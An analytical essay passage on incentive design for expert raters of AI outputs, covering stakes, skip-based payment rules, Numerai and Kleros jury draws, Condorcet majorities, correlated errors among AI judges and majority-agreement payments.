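Caution can keep out people who judge their own accuracy correctly. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, studied workers who can answer a question or skip it. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk, in which losses count for more than equal gains and people misjudge probabilities. Under their rule, with the average values from Tversky's experiments, a worker takes a job that breaks even at 67% accuracy only if she expects to be right at least about 87% of the time. The 85% expert would turn the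 job down even before counting her effort. To keep her, the buyer would have to cut the stake to about $17, which would still deter a bluffer who doesn't mind risk, because he leaves once the stake passes $12.22.

Caution is less of a problem once a rater has accepted the terms. If she can only win the fee or lose the stake, and she prefers more money to less, her best report is the one most likely to be upheld, however cautious she is. Payment rules with many possible scores don't guarantee this. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) observes that no existing rule for scoring raters against their peers has this property without strong assumptions. Rounding each score into a two-outcome lottery can give these rules the property, but pay then often tracks the quality of a rater's work less closely.

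Skilled people may also object to losing money for someone else's failure. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) considers penalizing all provers, the participants paid to produce proofs for a blockchain, when an attack succeeds. It concedes that provers may be less willing to post collateral if they can lose it even after submitting a proof themselves, and considers such penalties practical only when the stakes are small. An expert rater who loses money because of a faulty check is in much the same position.

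A stake can exclude skilled experts who have little money. Suppose an expert rates 20 answers a day, each rating requires a $20 stake, and settlement takes two weeks. She needs $5,600 on deposit to keep working. She can start with less if she rates one answer at a time and adds all her fees to her deposit, but bad luck early on may leave her unable to post another stake. For the same level of skill, the chance of this eventually happening is about 35% if she starts with exactly $20, about 10% with $40, and about 0.2% with $100. The stake also doesn't exclude a bluffer who can afford the losses and has some other reason to accept them.

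### Capped, earned and lent stakes

A cap on the stake lets in experts who are poorer or more cautious, but a low cap can make the scheme useless. In the example, the stake must be more than $5.50 to separate the expert from the bluffer, even with a perfect check and whatever the fee. With the 70% check, it must be more than $13. Below that, a fee high enough to cover the expert's effort and her undeserved losses also makes bluffing profitable.

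A rater without savings could earn her stake if the buyer withheld her first two $10 fees as the deposit. But a new bluffer would then risk only unpaid fees, and bluffing takes no effort. The buyer therefore has to hold the money until enough ratings have been settled to tell experts from bluffers. By the 5% standard used earlier, that takes about 22 ratings with a perfect check and about 180 with the 70% one, and few experts will wait that long for their first payment.

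Lenders could supply the stake instead. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) describes how blockchain operators already perform services using other people's tokens as collateral. If the lender bears the losses and the rater keeps part of the fees, the rater has no financial reason to stay away, so the lender has to work out whether she knows chemistry. A lender who specialises in chemists might do this better than the laboratory could, but a lender with no such advantage would have the same difficulty identifying competent raters as the laboratory.

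The same capital, borrowed or not, can also back several commitments at once, so the total at risk on paper exceeds the money available. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* calls this shared collateral. It can make bluffing profitable. A bluffer who puts a separate $20 deposit behind each of five ratings loses $17.50 on average. If one $20 deposit backs all five, he still collects $27.50 in fees but can lose only $20 however many ratings he gets wrong, so he makes about $8.50 on average.

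### Paying people to skip what they don't know

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents the best-known payment rule of this kind, designed for ordinary crowdsourcing, where workers couldn't put up their own money. The rule lets workers skip any question and pays them according to their answers to a few known-answer questions hidden in the task. In an example with three such questions, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles for each correct answer, stays the same for each skipped question and drops to zero after a single wrong answer, so the most a worker can earn is 80 cents.

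The worker stakes the reward she has accumulated so far. In the general version, the buyer picks a threshold T. A correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, so doubling corresponds to T = 1/2, and a wrong answer loses the reward. A worker who holds $1 and is right with probability p can expect p/T dollars from answering and $1 from skipping. T is therefore the break-even accuracy, and she should answer only when p exceeds it.

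Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives workers this incentive while meeting one mild condition, which they call "no free lunch": a worker whose every attempted known-answer question is wrong gets the minimum payment. To see why, set the minimum at zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so whatever happened on the other questions,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

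Someone who got one question wrong and skipped the rest earns nothing. If she had also answered one of the skipped questions, the left side would still have to equal zero. Payments can't be negative, so she must earn nothing whether that second answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step shows that a single mistake reduces the reward to zero whatever else she does. The "pay if wrong" term then disappears, and each correct answer has to multiply the reward by 1/T.

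When used to pick out experts, the rule has the drawback of paying people who do no work. With T set at two-thirds and three known-answer questions, an expert who is 85% sure of every answer earns 61% of the maximum on average. A bluffer earns 17% on average by answering everything, but 30% by skipping everything. Shah and Zhou proved that the buyer must pay something to people who skip everything, because otherwise they would guess. Adding more known-answer questions shrinks that payment. With ten, it falls below 2% of the maximum, but the expert then earns nothing four times out of five.

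They tried the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in nine tasks that ranged from labelling images to transcribing speech. Thirty-five workers did each task under each of three schemes: a fixed amount per correct answer, the skipping rule, and a version in which workers also stated how confident they were. Mistakes among attempted answers fell sharply under the two new schemes, at similar or lower cost. Some of that drop occurred because people skip the questions they find hard. For a fairer comparison, they took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skipping rule reduced errors in most cases, often by half or more.

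The experiments don't show how much of this came from the money, because no group had a skip button with ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou expected that moderate changes to the amounts would have made little difference in so short a trial. They also simulated workers who misjudged their chances, but the errors went equally in both directions, and workers who mostly overrated their chances would be a harder test. They argue that risk aversion matters little because workers who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day soon earn close to their average. That is reasonable when each task pays a few cents, but less so when the stake is $20.

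Later work made the rule more forgiving. *Millionaire* (2018) gives unsure workers a hint, such as a description of the pylons on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and assumes that they can then answer with confidence. A hint may be enough to recognise a bridge, but it won't give workers the knowledge they need to answer a question about organic chemistry. Geng and colleagues proposed giving less weight to workers who answer every question, since guessers often do, but experts also often answer every question within their field.

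### Whether bigger stakes mean better predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund that collects predictions from outside modellers, has long used real stakes settled by market results. It gives modellers financial data with disguised labels, and they may stake its token, NMR, on the models they submit. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the fund scores all submissions but uses only those with a stake, giving each a weight in its combined "Meta Model" that depends on the amount staked. Tokens lost on poor predictions are destroyed, whereas Kleros jurors receive the tokens that other jurors lose.

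Numerai pays in proportion to the stake, unlike the fixed fee in the chemistry example. A modeller who expects a positive score gains more by staking more, so the size of a stake could carry information about the score they expect. Starting with a round that opened on 6 November 2026, a modeller can earn up to 200% of the stake or lose up to 100% of it. A model that always hit one limit or the other would break even by hitting the upper limit one-third of the time, compared with half the time under the earlier equal limits.

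The fund claims only that a stake shows a prediction to be a genuine attempt, and says that trusting a prediction "is not the same as being right". It also advises newcomers to submit without a stake until they have seen live results, which addresses the problem of people misjudging their own ability. A buyer of ratings could similarly give new raters practice tasks without a stake.

Numerai made a stronger claim in an older blog post, *Achieving Meta Model Supremacy At Numerai*, writing that modellers who choose to stake "tend to have better performance". The post included a test on past data, measured by the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they fluctuate. A simple linear model scored 0.13, a standard machine-learning model 0.91 and the Meta Model 1.55. But Numerai had built that Meta Model from the 100 models that worked best together out of 200 staked ones. The test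 didn't include unstaked models or give every model equal weight, so the improvement may have come from combining many different models. Combining models could also explain why, according to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026*, the stake-weighted model outperforms any single internal one.

In the forum discussion *Are the Meta Model weights optimal?*, one participant asks whether weighting by stake favours people with more money or more appetite for risk. The reply is that stake weighting works well in practice, and that weighting by past results would need a long history and would give the wrong weights whenever someone changed their model. A participant in *The Un-Meta Model* warns that the most heavily staked models aren't necessarily the best. Staking doesn't require modelling skill either, as *Revolutionizing Staking* points out, since people can stake on the example model that Numerai supplies.

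The amount staked may also reflect recent luck. According to the blog post *Numerai staking data and patterns (June 25, 2019)*, total stakes fell from 2,585 NMR to 603 over nine rounds, mainly because of how earlier forecasts had performed. A useful test would compare the accuracy of the most heavily staked models with the plain average of all staked models in each round. *About the Stake Weighted Meta Model* includes a script that anyone with the data can use to do this for the top 3, 10 and 30 models.

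Under Numerai's older payout formula, fees could become too low for experts without any change in the break-even accuracy. Once total stakes passed a threshold, Numerai scaled scores down, which shrank both gains and losses. A modeller still needed a positive score to profit, but the profit paid for less work. Participants in *The Un-Meta Model* saw falling yields and predicted that serious data scientists would lose interest.

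In a more controlled study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three AI models to predict whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and to bet play money at even odds.

| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 coins | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| above that | 170 | 98.8% |

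Here larger stakes clearly went with better predictions. Timing may explain part of this, because the models became richer and more accurate over the four rounds, so they could afford their biggest bets when they were already doing well. More importantly, each model bet more on the questions that were easier for it. That pattern isn't enough to select experts, because a bluffer can just as consistently stake more on the guesses that feel safest. The buyer needs the people who stake more to be better than the people who stake less.

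Human traders don't always manage even the first kind of consistency. In O'Reilly's *Quants on the Job*, a practitioner who kept careful records of colleagues' bets reports that even the best traders bet more when they were wrong than when they were right. Large amounts can also distort decisions. *Higher stakes lead to worse stock performance, research finds* (Alsup, 2022) reports that people are more willing to sell a stock that has halved in price if they own one share than if they own 1,000.

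Returns on stakes are a poor measure of skill on their own. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki gave AI agents $10 of play money to stake on their own models over four rounds. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 returned 20.2%, those running Kimi K3 returned 11.1%, and those running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned 2.2%. Bencsik and colleagues attributed Opus's lead over GPT mostly to better predictions, but its lead over Kimi in roughly equal parts to prediction quality, staking decisions and rounds that Kimi's agents had missed. A buyer who promoted raters according to their winnings would therefore reward staking decisions and participation as well as prediction quality.

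### How Sapien and Reppo set stakes

Sapien pays data labellers more per task if they put up a larger stake. According to its documentation, a contributor who locks up 250 of the company's tokens for 30 days has each task reward multiplied by 1.004. Locking up 2,500 tokens for a year raises the multiplier to 1.5, the same bonus that the top 20% of performers receive. Anyone who withdraws early pays a 20% penalty.

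This weakens the stake as a filter. If a 1.5 multiplier applied in the chemistry example and an overturned rating still cost $20, the break-even accuracy would fall from 67% to 57%, and the bluffer's average loss would shrink from $3.50 to 75 cents. Sapien also responds to an occasional poor task with only a warning, retraining or a temporary restriction. Repeated problems can cost up to 25% of the stake, and only malice or fraud can cost all of it. These gradual penalties protect experts from an occasional unfair verdict, but they also give bluffers time to earn before they lose anything. Sapien's terms include no data on whether contributors who stake more are more accurate.

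Reppo runs markets for AI training data in which participants lock up its REPPO token to get voting power, with more for larger and longer locks. They vote for or against submissions and whole markets, which Reppo calls datanets. Their power declines steadily during each voting period, so early votes count for more. Voters can change their votes between periods, but the tokens stay locked for the full term. Reppo's *Stake-Assured Human Feedback* describes rewards for useful participation but no slashing for a bad vote. A bluffer risks having money tied up in a token whose price may fall, as does an expert with the same holding.

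Reppo states that it doesn't treat locked capital as a substitute for domain knowledge, and that stake "does not create expertise where none exists". Expertise is supposed to come from the owner of each datanet, who decides who may take part and what standard their work must meet.

Reppo claims that, given good task design and credible entry rules, competition backed by stakes can find useful signal faster than flat-rate annotation alone, but it offers no figures. To test the claim, it would have to give the same qualified raters the same tasks with and without the lock, and compare their accuracy and how many agreed to take part.

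## Drawing raters at random

The fee and the stake influence who joins the pool of raters. Software then assigns each item to a rater drawn at random from the pool, so that nobody can pick their own work. Suppose one chemistry item in five is easy, and the bluffer gets 75% of the easy items and half of the others right, for an average of 55%. If he can browse the queue and take only easy items, settlement upholds three-quarters of his ratings. With the $10 fee, the $20 stake and a perfect check, he makes $2.50 a rating, the same as the expert makes after accounting for her effort. When software assigns the items at random, he goes back to losing $3.50 a rating.

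The system has to penalise raters for refusing an item, or they can still choose their items by turning down whatever looks hard. Kleros penalises jurors who never reveal a vote, and so does the similar court for the Solana blockchain that Schuh describes in *Accord* (2026). But such a penalty also hurts an expert who skips a question outside her field rather than guess.

Drawing jurors at random also makes a panel hard to bribe in advance. In the Kleros example with almost 3,000 candidates, a briber who wanted an even chance of controlling a majority of the panel would have to pay about half the candidates before the draw, assuming equal stakes. Once the software selects the three jurors, the briber needs to pay only two of them.

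None of this works if someone can influence the draw. Lesaege and colleagues describe an attacker who files a dispute against herself, fills most of the panel with her own accounts, adds one victim and outvotes the victim to take their deposit. When they wrote, Kleros took its random numbers from the Ethereum blockchain, where a miner could discard a block that gave an unfavourable number but would lose the reward for that block. Accord accepts only one random number per dispute and checks a proof that the provider didn't choose it, so nobody can keep drawing until they get a panel they like. A laboratory that runs its own draw could be tempted to redraw in this way to get a flattering evaluation of its model. It could reassure outsiders by announcing beforehand that the draw will use a future public number it doesn't control.

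### How often one actor controls a panel

A rater's draw weight is their share of the total chance of selection. Suppose one actor, who may be a person or a group working together, holds a share q of the draw weight. In a large pool, the actor's chance of getting at least two of three seats is

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

At q = 25%, that comes to about 16%. The table gives the chance of holding a majority at the panel sizes Kleros reaches through appeals.

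| Seats on the panel | Actor with 25% | Actor with 40% | Actor with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 7% | 29% | 71% |
| 15 | 2% | 21% | 79% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

Larger panels protect the buyer only while the actor holds less than half of the weight. Above half, they make the actor's control more certain, and as Schuh points out, appealing to a bigger panel from the same pool can't undo that control. If the actor holds 40%, adding seats helps slowly. Going from three seats to 31 costs the buyer ten times as much in fees and still leaves the actor in control of about one panel in eight.

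### What a majority adds to skill

The same arithmetic shows how a panel's accuracy compares with that of its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer, each with the same chance p of being right. He assumed that they err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty if p is above one-half and falls if p is below one-half. For three voters, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

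This formula gives the earlier figures of 94% for three experts and 57% for three bluffers. Seven experts reach 99%, but seven bluffers reach only 61%, and 31 bluffers reach 71%, according to Schuh. Matching a single expert would take more than 100 bluffers and cost over $1,000 per item in fees.

A fair draw reproduces the mix of raters in the pool. If one rater in five is an expert and the rest are bluffers, about half of all three-person panels contain no expert, and only one in ten has an expert majority. Panels drawn from this pool are right 66% of the time.

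The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. Under Condorcet's assumptions, only the margin counts, so a 2–1 verdict is no more reliable than one rater's opinion. If a buyer takes the dissenter's stake after a 2–1 vote, the dissenter will have been right 15% of the time among experts and 45% of the time among bluffers.

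Honest mistakes also make capture easier than the table shows, because the actor doesn't need a majority if other raters mistakenly vote the same way. Take an actor with 25% of the draw weight who always votes for the wrong one of two answers. If everyone else is an expert, a panel of three returns the wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 6% without the actor. If everyone else is a bluffer, the panel is wrong 63% of the time. Enlarging the panel to seven lowers the chance of a wrong answer to 22% with experts but raises it to 69% with bluffers. A buyer who doesn't know how skilled the pool is could therefore make a wrong answer more likely by adding seats for security.

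### Mistakes that raters share

Condorcet's figures depend on independent errors, which real raters seldom make. Some items mislead almost everyone, and people with the same training or sources tend to get the same things wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models this by giving each item its own chance of being answered correctly, which is the same for every voter. If the correlation between raters' mistakes is 0.4, on a scale where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together, the model predicts that a majority of three experts will be right 87% of the time, which is barely better than one expert for three times the fees. The study tested trading signals from three AI models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had erred independently, and their errors were so correlated that their three votes were worth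 only 1.03 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven companies. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of voters:

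effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such models could never raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, whereas independent voters with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using only one model per company didn't help, and neither did giving more weight to the more accurate models.

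People did better than the models. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between four and six votes, depending on the dataset. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority of 100 annotators as the right answer for each pair, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. The models' figures are still relevant to human panels when raters start from an AI model's answer. Three people who consult the same assistant and accept its suggestions cast close to one vote, and drawing raters at random doesn't prevent this if most of the pool uses the assistant.

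### Weighting the draw by stake, by person or by record

Kleros draws jurors in proportion to their stakes because their identities are unknown. Someone who spreads $1,000 over 50 accounts has the same total chance of being drawn as someone who keeps it in one, so the court needs no proof of identity. But Accord limits each account to one seat per round. Kleros avoided this limit because it rewards people for splitting their stakes, and Schuh concedes that one person can hold several accounts.

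A stake-weighted draw favours wealth, which may have little to do with skill. A draw by person gives every rater the same chance, but it is easy to cheat without proof of identity. In a pool of 100 people, someone who opens 50 extra accounts gets about a third of the entries at almost no cost.

Proof-of-personhood systems try to prevent this by establishing that each account belongs to a different human, preferably without a government or company vouching for it. The one most closely tied to Kleros is Proof of Humanity. According to *Proof of Humanity*, a note from the Ethereum engineering company Nethermind, applicants submit their name, a photo and a video that shows their face and account address. They also pay a deposit and need someone to vouch for them. Others can challenge an application, and Kleros jurors then decide whether the applicant is a duplicate.

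If only people on the register could judge disputes about the register, an attacker who got enough false entries onto it could keep them there. Lesaege and colleagues therefore recommended choosing jurors for those disputes by stake alone. But whoever stakes the most then controls the court that decides who counts as human, as a participant in the forum discussion *Human Jurors, Human Courts?* complained.

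Kleros has also studied a combination in which the draw is still proportional to stake but each verified person can hold only one seat. An attacker with one verified account then can't win a majority, however much they stake. An attacker who can forge identities still needs a large stake, though somewhat less than without the one-seat limit, because each honest juror leaves the draw after being picked once while the attacker's remaining accounts stay in. If a few large honest holders own 20% of the stake and the rest is widely spread, the attacker needs about 40% of the stake instead of 50%, according to Kleros's approximation.

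Proof of personhood shows only that a rater is a distinct person. To raise the skill of the panel, the buyer has to weight the draw by something related to skill, such as past accuracy. The next table compares draws from the pool in which one rater in five is an expert. In the last row, only raters who have passed a test of 22 settled ratings can be picked. With a perfect check, about 95% of experts and 5% of bluffers pass.

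| How the draw works | Experts' share of seats | Panels of three that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance per person | 20% | 66% |
| By stake, if experts stake twice as much as bluffers | 33% | 72% |
| By stake, if bluffers stake twice as much as experts | 11% | 62% |
| Only raters who passed the test | 83% | 89% |

Weighting the draw by stake helps only modestly, even when experts stake more. Weighting by past accuracy does far better here, but it requires a trustworthy way to check raters' answers. It also requires linking each account to a real person, since a bluffer who fails could otherwise open a new account and try again. If the chance of passing by luck is one in 20, someone with 20 accounts will probably pass with at least one. A rater's record can also go out of date, or mislead if the test items were easier than the actual work.

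Kleros says it can't simply copy the reputation systems of ordinary crowdsourcing platforms because those platforms can learn more about their users and can punish misconduct as they find it, without writing every rule into the software in advance. An AI company that signs contracts with its raters can usually do both, so it has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a stake-weighted draw, which Kleros adopted because it had no usable proof of identity.

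### Narrowing the pool to a specialism

A buyer can also raise the share of experts by deciding who may enter the draw. In the original Kleros court, jurors select themselves by choosing a subcourt, and the prospect of losses is supposed to keep out those unsuited to it. Nethermind considered relying on this self-selection while designing a way to judge evidence of misconduct by validators, the operators who confirm Ethereum transactions. Jurors would probably have to understand computer networking and the Ethereum protocol, so the company looked for a way to supplement self-selection.

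The obvious addition was a register of qualified jurors with a deposit from each applicant, much like the reserved list that Ast and colleagues sketched. Nethermind cites a precedent, a list of tokens that Kleros jurors curate. When someone submitted the "Baer token", a challenger showed that the team had fake social media profiles and that its chief technology officer claimed to work at an Oxford research group that didn't exist. Challengers can expose a false credential, but they would find it much harder to show that someone with a genuine degree is bad at the job. Nethermind saw several problems with using credentials directly and instead proposed a web of trust, in which people vouch for one another.

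The software must be able to read a juror's qualification, whoever grants it. Kleros has been working on soulbound tokens, which are digital certificates that the holder can't sell or give away. A training provider might issue one to people who complete a course in HTML, and a court for website disputes could then draw jurors only from its holders. Similarly, in Accord, a professional society can, for example, certify that an account belongs to a licensed dentist. The software checks the certificate when the juror joins and again at each draw, so a juror whose certificate has expired or been revoked can't join new panels. Schuh warns that a careless issuer will admit unqualified jurors, and that requiring a credential raises jurors' competence but not their independence.

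Kleros 2.0, a new version of the court, makes the drawing system replaceable, so different courts can have different entry rules. Kleros (2026) reports that the beta version opened in November 2024 to testers of the new court, jurors from the original court and people registered on Proof of Humanity. Kleros said at the launch that entrants had to claim an access token and stake between 8,400 and 10,000 PNK. The largest stake is only 19% bigger than the smallest, so each account has almost the same chance of being drawn. None of the entry conditions concerned knowledge of a subject.

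Kleros was still testing entry by qualification in 2026. In February, Kleros (2026) announced the first successful test of a dispute restricted to holders of a soulbound token, and added a module for Argentine consumer disputes to its code. According to Kleros (2026), in May it was still preparing to move from the beta to a stable version, and the original court, where jurors choose their own subcourts, was still running. A review of the new code had also found that some of the tokens used as entry qualifications could be transferred, which would let a bluffer get in by buying one.

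Kleros' *New dispute kit gated for Argentinian consumer protection lawyers* is the most specific attempt so far to put expertise on a panel. It draws jurors by stake from accredited lawyers and requires at least one to be accredited in consumer protection. If only the last seat is open and no such specialist has been drawn, the software redraws that seat until it selects one.

Guaranteeing a specialist one seat on a panel helps much less than guaranteeing specialists a majority, because the other members can outvote her. Suppose she is right 85% of the time and the other two panelists are right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 72% of the time, so the buyer would do better to ask her alone. The other two would each have to be right about 70% of the time for the panel to match her. Lawyers from other fields may well manage that on a consumer case,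 but two random raters on a panel with a chemist probably wouldn't.

### The price of a small pool

Narrowing a pool makes it cheaper to capture. If 3,000 raters each stake $1,000, an actor must stake $2 million to hold 40% of the total. If the pool is narrowed to 30 qualified chemists, $20,000 is enough, as long as the actor can pass the entry check.

Skill makes up for much of this. The mixed pool in which one rater in five is an expert gives the wrong answer 34% of the time without any attack. A pool of experts reaches that error rate only when an actor who always votes for the wrong answer holds about 28% of the draw weight. In the example with 30 chemists, that takes a stake of about $12,000. For ordinary ratings, where nobody would spend that much to change the result, the specialist pool is clearly better. This changes when a few ratings decide whether a company can release a valuable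 product, or when the actor can reuse the same stake to influence many ratings. A buyer can limit the damage by capping each verified person's draw weight, which is easy for an AI company that knows its raters.

Kleros suggests restricting the first panel to qualified jurors while allowing appeals to an open court. As in the Korean translation example, the jurors on appeal would look for signs of an attack. They might recognise an obvious takeover, but would be much less likely to notice an attacker who captured the panel and wrote plausible justifications, because the open court lacks the expertise to see through them.

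Kleros has also studied favouring jurors whose qualifications are rare in the pool, so that a jury draws on several kinds of expertise. A website dispute would then be likely to get both programmers and designers. This could also reduce shared mistakes, but it gives an attacker a reason to corrupt whoever issues the qualifications, because a false qualification that only the attacker holds would count as rare. In a worst case where all honest jurors hold the same genuine qualification, Kleros calculates that an attacker who can issue one false kind needs 39.7% of the stake to expect half the seats. An attacker who can issue two false kinds needs 31.7%, and one who can issue three needs 25%.

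## Paying raters for agreement when no answer is known

A buyer without an answer key can still compare raters with each other. The simplest scheme, used by Kleros, pays raters who vote with the majority and takes money from those who don't. The Kleros founders defended this scheme by considering a single juror whose colleagues are honest. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, asked what happens when every juror cares only about the money.

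### Jurors who care only about payment

In their model, a group of jurors votes on a case that has one true answer, which nobody can check afterwards. Each juror decides how much effort to spend, forms an opinion, and then votes either for that opinion or against it. An effort function f(x) gives the chance that the opinion is right after x units of effort, where one unit costs the juror as much as losing one unit of money. It starts at one-half, because a juror who ignores the evidence can only guess. For a well-informed juror it rises with effort. For a misinformed juror it falls, because the harder she thinks about the case, the further her mistaken background knowledge leads her astray. The paper's typical examples are

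well-informed: f(x) = 1 − e^(−x)/2

misinformed: f(x) = e^(−x)/2.

After one unit of effort, the first juror is right 82% of the time and the second 18%. Neither knows which kind she is, but both can compare their opinions with the outcomes of past cases. A juror whose opinion is usually in the minority learns to vote against it.

Let Q be the extra payment a juror can expect for voting for the true answer instead of the false one. A well-informed juror keeps working until the expected gain in payment from a little more effort only just makes up for that effort, which happens when f′(x) × Q = 1. With the example function, she makes no effort unless Q is above 2. Her accuracy is then 1 − 1/Q, so she is right 75% of the time if Q is 4 and 90% if Q is 10.

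The conscientious non-chemist responds much less to money. Suppose effort can raise her accuracy from 50% to at most 55%, with f(x) = 0.55 − 0.05e^(−x). She then has no reason to start work until Q passes 20, so at the payment that makes an expert 90% accurate, she would still guess and be right only half the time.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach proved that doing no work is always an equilibrium, meaning that if no juror works, none gains by being the only one to start. Every vote is then a coin toss, so the other jurors are as likely to split 7–3 for the true answer as 7–3 against it. A vote for the true answer therefore earns the same on average as a vote for the false one, which makes Q zero, and effort earns nothing extra. The proof covers every payment rule that depends only on how many jurors voted the same way, so a bigger stake can't remove this equilibrium.

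Every equilibrium also has a counterpart in which all the jurors vote the opposite way. Suppose the jurors work hard, vote for their opinions and reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If they all did the same work but voted against their opinions, they would reach the wrong verdict 90% of the time and receive the same payments. Again, no juror would gain by being the only one to stop voting this way.

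Payments alone therefore can't guarantee the truth, so the authors simulated which equilibrium 100 jurors would reach. The jurors began by putting in some effort and voting for their opinions, then adjusted over 50 more rounds after seeing how the others had voted. When a majority vote earned less than about 2.5 and a minority vote earned nothing, the verdicts were mostly random. When a majority vote earned more than that, the group nearly always found the truth if a large enough majority was well-informed, and nearly always chose the false answer if a large enough majority was misinformed. With an even mix, the verdicts stayed random. When jurors instead started with almost no effort, their effort stayed low.

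One set of payments was calculated to make 75% of votes correct at the lowest cost. It worked for a few rounds, then became less effective because it paid almost the same on either side of a close vote, so jurors put in less effort. Payments based on a looser version of the calculation gave good results whenever more than three-quarters of the jurors were well-informed.

In these simulations, larger payments strengthened whatever most jurors already tended to believe. They couldn't improve the mix of jurors, because jurors in the model can't leave.

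### How an expert loses to a shared mistake

A pool of raters can be right on average and still be reliably wrong about one kind of item. Suppose three raters compare two answers and the majority vote decides the rating, with the usual $10 fee and $20 stake. As in the earlier example, the longer answer is better 70% of the time. An ordinary rater picks the longer answer 80% of the time regardless of which is better, so she is right 62% of the time. The expert is right 85% of the time, whether the longer or the shorter answer is better, and spends $3 worth of effort. The table compares the expert with a rater who always picks the longer answer, when the other two panelists are ordinary raters.

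| Rater | Right | Upheld when the longer answer is better | Upheld when the shorter answer is better | Average result per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% | 87% | 45% | loses $0.68 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 70% | 96% | 96% | gains $8.80 |

The expert loses more on a larger panel because the majority picks the longer answer more reliably. With seven seats, her average loss grows to $3.06. If she works out what the others are doing, her best response is to stop reading the answers and pick the longer one too.

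### Guessing what others will say

Legal scholars have objected that such payments reward guessing instead of judging. Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmueller argue that a Kleros juror has to predict what the majority will decide, whereas an arbitrator asks which outcome the facts and the rules best justify. On this view, a juror who reaches the right result by anticipating the other jurors has only made a successful prediction. Arbitrators also try to persuade one another, while Kleros counts jurors' votes.

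That is a serious point about whether a ruling deserves the legal standing of an arbitral award, but an AI laboratory has less reason to care how a rater arrived at a correct rating. It should worry about Jinzhe Tan's version of the point. Tan wrote on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's blog in 2022 that jurors may settle on the simplest answer instead of the correct one, and recalled that school students tell each other to choose C on any multiple-choice question they can't solve. If jurors adopted a rule like that, the court would reward them for following it, which would strengthen their belief in it.

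Abeer Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replied on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's blog that Kleros jurors have evidence and a written court policy, which should make some outcomes look fairer than others, so their options aren't arbitrary. Jurors can also publish their analysis, argue about cases in Telegram groups and appeal. Sharma added that crowds often do better than experts and that trained judges have biases too. Sharma also said that critics had produced no good evidence of unjust rulings, even though 779 jurors had by then resolved 1,365 disputes.

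Courts don't fine judges for disagreeing with colleagues, so the comparison with judges is only partly fair. The number of resolved disputes doesn't measure how many the jurors got right. Discussion can spread a good argument, but jurors can also learn from it which way the vote is going, and Sharma's own conditions for a wise crowd include independent thinking. Tan had proposed giving two groups the same case, with an obvious but unjust answer available to only one of them, to see whether their verdicts differed. Sharma called this a good suggestion.

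### A coin that everyone could see

Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, tested payments based on the majority's answer to a question that needed no skill. They recruited 120 students in eight sessions of 15. In each round, everyone in a group saw the same picture of a coin and privately reported heads or tails. The majority report counted as the truth.

In the first part of the experiment, a student earned $6 for matching the majority in all 16 rounds and $1 otherwise. Nobody had a reason to prefer heads or tails. The majority reported the true face every time, and 82% of the students never made a false report.

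Camera and colleagues then gave each student a label, heads or tails. A student earned $6 if the majority report matched her label and $1 if it didn't, so students with the wrong label could profit by lying together if they were the majority. In a third part, they cut the $6 to $5 and added $1 for anyone who reported with the majority. In half the sessions, students played these two parts in groups of three. The table shows how often the majority reported the truth when most or all of the group stood to gain from a lie.

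| Payment | Groups of 15 | Groups of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the label only | 16% | 27% |
| Depends on the label, plus $1 for conforming | 0% | 13% |

Pooling both group sizes gives 25% without the conformity payment and 11% with it. The figures for groups of 15 come from only four groups, but the change in individual behaviour was large. The students in the minority whose label matched the coin wanted the truth to win, but they could expect to be outvoted, and the extra dollar paid them to side with the majority. They made false reports 11% of the time without the dollar and 53% of the time with it.

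Some people told the truth at a cost to themselves, but too few. The authors calculate that when two-thirds of a group would gain from a lie, the truth still wins if more than a quarter of the group always reports honestly. Only about 14% of students never lied when they held the majority label and it differed from the coin.

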